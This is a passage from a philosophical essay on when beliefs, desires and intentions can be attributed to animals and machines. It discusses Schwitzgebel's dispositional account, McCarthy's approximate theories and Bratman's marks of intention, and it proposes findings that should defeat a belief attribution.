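All this suggests that belief is a cluster concept, which we apply on the strength of several features without requiring any fixed set of them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a similar view in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002). He argues that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it, in the respects that matter. If a woman believes that her keys are in the kitchen, she will tend to look there, to say so if asked, to feel surprised if they are missing, and to conclude that she didn't leave them at work. Each disposition can fail to show itself if something, such as paralysis, interferes.

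People often have some of these dispositions but not others. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who has read that a bridge is closed but keeps absent-mindedly taking his usual route towards it. If asked, the driver would say the bridge is closed, but he drives as if it were open. Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't insist on a yes or no answer to whether the driver believes it is closed. We can describe what the driver would do and say in various circumstances, and there may be no further fact to discover.

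Bennett might object that if "belief" only abbreviates a list of dispositions, it can't explain the behaviour on the list. The objection is serious if we attribute the belief only after observing every disposition. But we usually observe a few and use them to predict others. If the woman says that her keys are in the kitchen, we can predict where she will go before she moves. Another difficulty is that some of Schwitzgebel's dispositions concern conscious experience. We don't know whether an ant feels anything when it fails to find its nest, so we couldn't complete its profile even if we could predict all its movements.

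Researchers can study belief before they have settled what it is. Allen compares this to early work on gold, which chemists identified by its density, hardness, colour and reactions long before they understood atoms. If they had made those properties the definition of gold, they would have decided in advance that nothing without them could be gold. Instead they compared many samples and eventually fitted gold into a theory of atomic structure. Allen acknowledges that research on mental states might end differently, because scientists might find that what we now group together is too varied for one theory and give up the grouping.

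In a 1999 paper on animal concepts, Allen applied this approach to the question of when an animal has a concept, such as that of a tree. He suggested that it is reasonable to attribute the concept to an animal that meets three conditions:

- It systematically distinguishes some trees from some things that aren't trees.
- It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
- It can learn to distinguish them better as a result.

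He offered these as evidence that an animal has a concept, not as a definition of having one. An animal that meets them does more than respond to a shape, because it treats some of its own responses as mistakes. But failing them doesn't prove that it has no concept. Roskies makes a similar point with a medical example. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with the disease have no rash and many people with a rash have something else. Davidson treats language as both necessary and sufficient for thought, but other evidence can count without being either.

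### Exact answers from an approximate theory

We can answer many questions definitely using a vague concept. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy explained how, proposing that mental terms be defined relative to an approximate theory. He held that such a term has meaning only within its theory, and that we can't define it more precisely than the theory allows.

His simplest illustration is a quantity *u* that depends on three others, *x*, *y* and *z*. When all three are 1, *u* is 3. When *x* is 2 and the others are 1, *u* is 5. The theory treats the three quantities as separable, so we can change *x* and leave the others alone. Within the theory, then, it is definitely true that if *x* had been 2, *u* would have been 5. In the world, however, changing *x* might also change *y*, and then *u* might not be 5.

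In McCarthy's everyday example, one ski instructor says that a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees, and another says that he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine in detail a world in which the pupil stood differently. Whether their theory is a good one depends on much more than one fall.

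We reason similarly when we say that the woman would have gone to the hall if she had thought her keys were there. We imagine changing one belief and leaving her desires and other beliefs as they were. Probably no single change to her brain would do exactly that, and there may be no good answer to the question of precisely which brain states count as having the belief. McCarthy says that a useful concept such as deliberate action "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". But the statement about the hall can still be true, and it can help us predict what she will do when someone tells her where the keys are.

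Experiments that spoil the sugar can show whether the rat believes that the lever or the chain produces it. Whether belief and desire are a good approximate theory of what rats do is a separate question, and the answer depends on how well the theory has predicted rats' behaviour in general, including when they act from habit. A theory can also apply to a system only some of the time. We can explain what a woman does by her beliefs when she is awake, but not when she is under an anaesthetic, and a sleepwalker is a doubtful case.

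McCarthy also doubted that anyone could write a general rule for which physical states of a machine count as which beliefs. He proposed judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine instead. In a good assignment, the machine has the beliefs we would expect in its circumstances, whether or not they are true. For example, if an assignment has a delivery robot believing that a door is open but planning a route that avoids the door for no reason, we should look for a better assignment.

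### Wanting without intending

McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities one at a time. He thought the machines of 1979 often had beliefs but rarely had beliefs about beliefs, and he refused to answer critics who said a machine had no mental qualities "unless it also does X". Davidson would disagree, because he thinks nothing can have beliefs, desires or intentions without having all three. He accepts borderline cases, but sees a large difference between having some of these attitudes and having none.

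Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, separates agency from belief. She cites an experiment in which seven-month-olds watched one object move towards another and stop short, after which the second object moved. They looked longer at this than at a scene in which the objects touched. When people replaced the objects, contact made no such difference, which suggests that the infants expected people to move without a push. Steward argues that we can understand the idea of an agent, something that moves itself in pursuit of goals, before we have a full concept of belief. She concludes that many animals may be agents even if Davidson is right that they have no beliefs. The experiment concerns how infants see others, so it can't show that any animal is an agent, but it does suggest that the idea of an agent doesn't depend on a full concept of belief.

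We can also separate wanting from intending. On Bratman's account, an intention settles a question, resists reconsideration, and prompts a search for means. The woman can rationally want both to go out and to stay in with a book, but once she intends to go out, it would be irrational to intend to stay in as well. She won't reopen the question if the book becomes slightly more exciting, but she will if she hears that her friend is ill.

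An animal could have desires without any of this. Suppose a rat is halfway to one of two feeders when we slightly strengthen the smell of food at the other. If the rat turns round, and turns back when we strengthen the first smell, it may want both foods and follow whichever desire is stronger at the moment. We would have no evidence that it had settled on either.

The rat's persistence alone isn't good evidence of an intention, because a rolling ball keeps going too. We should test whether a large change, such as the smell of a cat, makes the rat reconsider. We could also block its path when the two feeders have become equally attractive and equally easy to reach. If it repeatedly looked for another way to the feeder it had originally chosen, it would show some signs of commitment to that feeder. We would still have to rule out that it was only following its habits or avoiding a turn.

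Some animals provide for the future, which relates to the third mark. Raby and colleagues (2007) taught western scrub jays that they would get breakfast in one compartment but not in another. When the birds unexpectedly had food to store in the evening, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. This suggests that they took steps to meet a later need. It doesn't show that they had settled on a plan or would have resisted changing it, so we can credit them with one sign of intention without claiming all three.

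Sinhababu would say that sufficiently complex desires and beliefs could produce all the marks of intention Bratman describes. Even if so, the marks are useful, because many desires and beliefs don't produce them. We can report that an animal wants food, believes a lever produces it and shows no sign of commitment, without deciding whether intention is a separate kind of state.

### Findings that should defeat an attribution

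Heyes and Dickinson raise the main objection to doing without a definition. They demand that people who explain behaviour by beliefs say when it would be wrong to do so. Otherwise someone can always invent beliefs and desires to fit the behaviour, as with Bennett's animal that climbed a tree. Allen discusses an extreme example from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, in which a man lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. The man might think that someone is asking him about the theory and that lighting a cigarette means no in the questioner's language.

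Allen replies that one action like this would not be good evidence for those beliefs. If our only reason for thinking a man believes it will rain is that he is carrying an umbrella, explaining the umbrella by that belief is circular. Usually we have other evidence, such as that he warned his friends or put his houseplants out in the yard. Like Bennett, Allen expects a belief to have some basis in experience. If the smoker could not have learned the strange signal, we have good reason to reject the explanation.

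This reply rules out some invented beliefs, but Heyes and Dickinson can fairly ask for more. We can meet their demand by listing findings that should make us withdraw an attribution:

- The animal repeatedly gets clear evidence against the supposed belief, yet behaves as before or even changes in the opposite direction, like the pigeon that went back to pecking after food came without it.
- It keeps working for something that it refuses when offered. This counts against the desire but not necessarily against the belief.
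- One simple mechanism explains the whole class of behaviour, as it might with the chameleon's tongue.
- Changing the inner state that supposedly carries the belief makes no difference to what the animal or machine does.
- Every new episode requires another belief or desire for which there is no independent evidence.

None of these findings defines a lack of belief, and someone could explain away almost any of them once. Researchers should therefore say in advance which result would count against their explanation, and check that the animal could perceive the change and still wanted the outcome.

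To test Malcolm's dog, we could let him chase the cat to the oak, then hold him back while he watches it climb the maple and hears it there. If he believes that the cat is wherever he last saw it, he should run to the maple when we release him. If he runs to the oak instead, and keeps doing so in later trials while still eager to catch the cat, we should stop saying that he barks at the oak because he thinks the cat is in it. Perhaps the end of a chase makes him bark at whichever tree he was running towards. We would still have other reasons to attribute beliefs to him.

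A definition would still be useful for some purposes. Without one, we can't say how many species have beliefs or when the first believer evolved. Two research groups may appear to disagree about whether bees have beliefs when they only draw the line in different places. Someone who wants a particular answer can also choose the criteria that favour it. Publishing the result for each criterion, as in the table, makes this easier to notice but doesn't settle where to draw the line.

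Sometimes we still need to draw a line. A court may have to decide whether a confused man intended to take someone else's coat, and it can't answer "to some degree" if the law requires a yes or no. Roskies notes that how we should treat animals depends at least partly on what their minds can do, so a vague answer about their minds can also leave it unclear how to treat them. But this isn't always so. Davidson denied that creatures without language can think, yet saw no reason to treat them less kindly.
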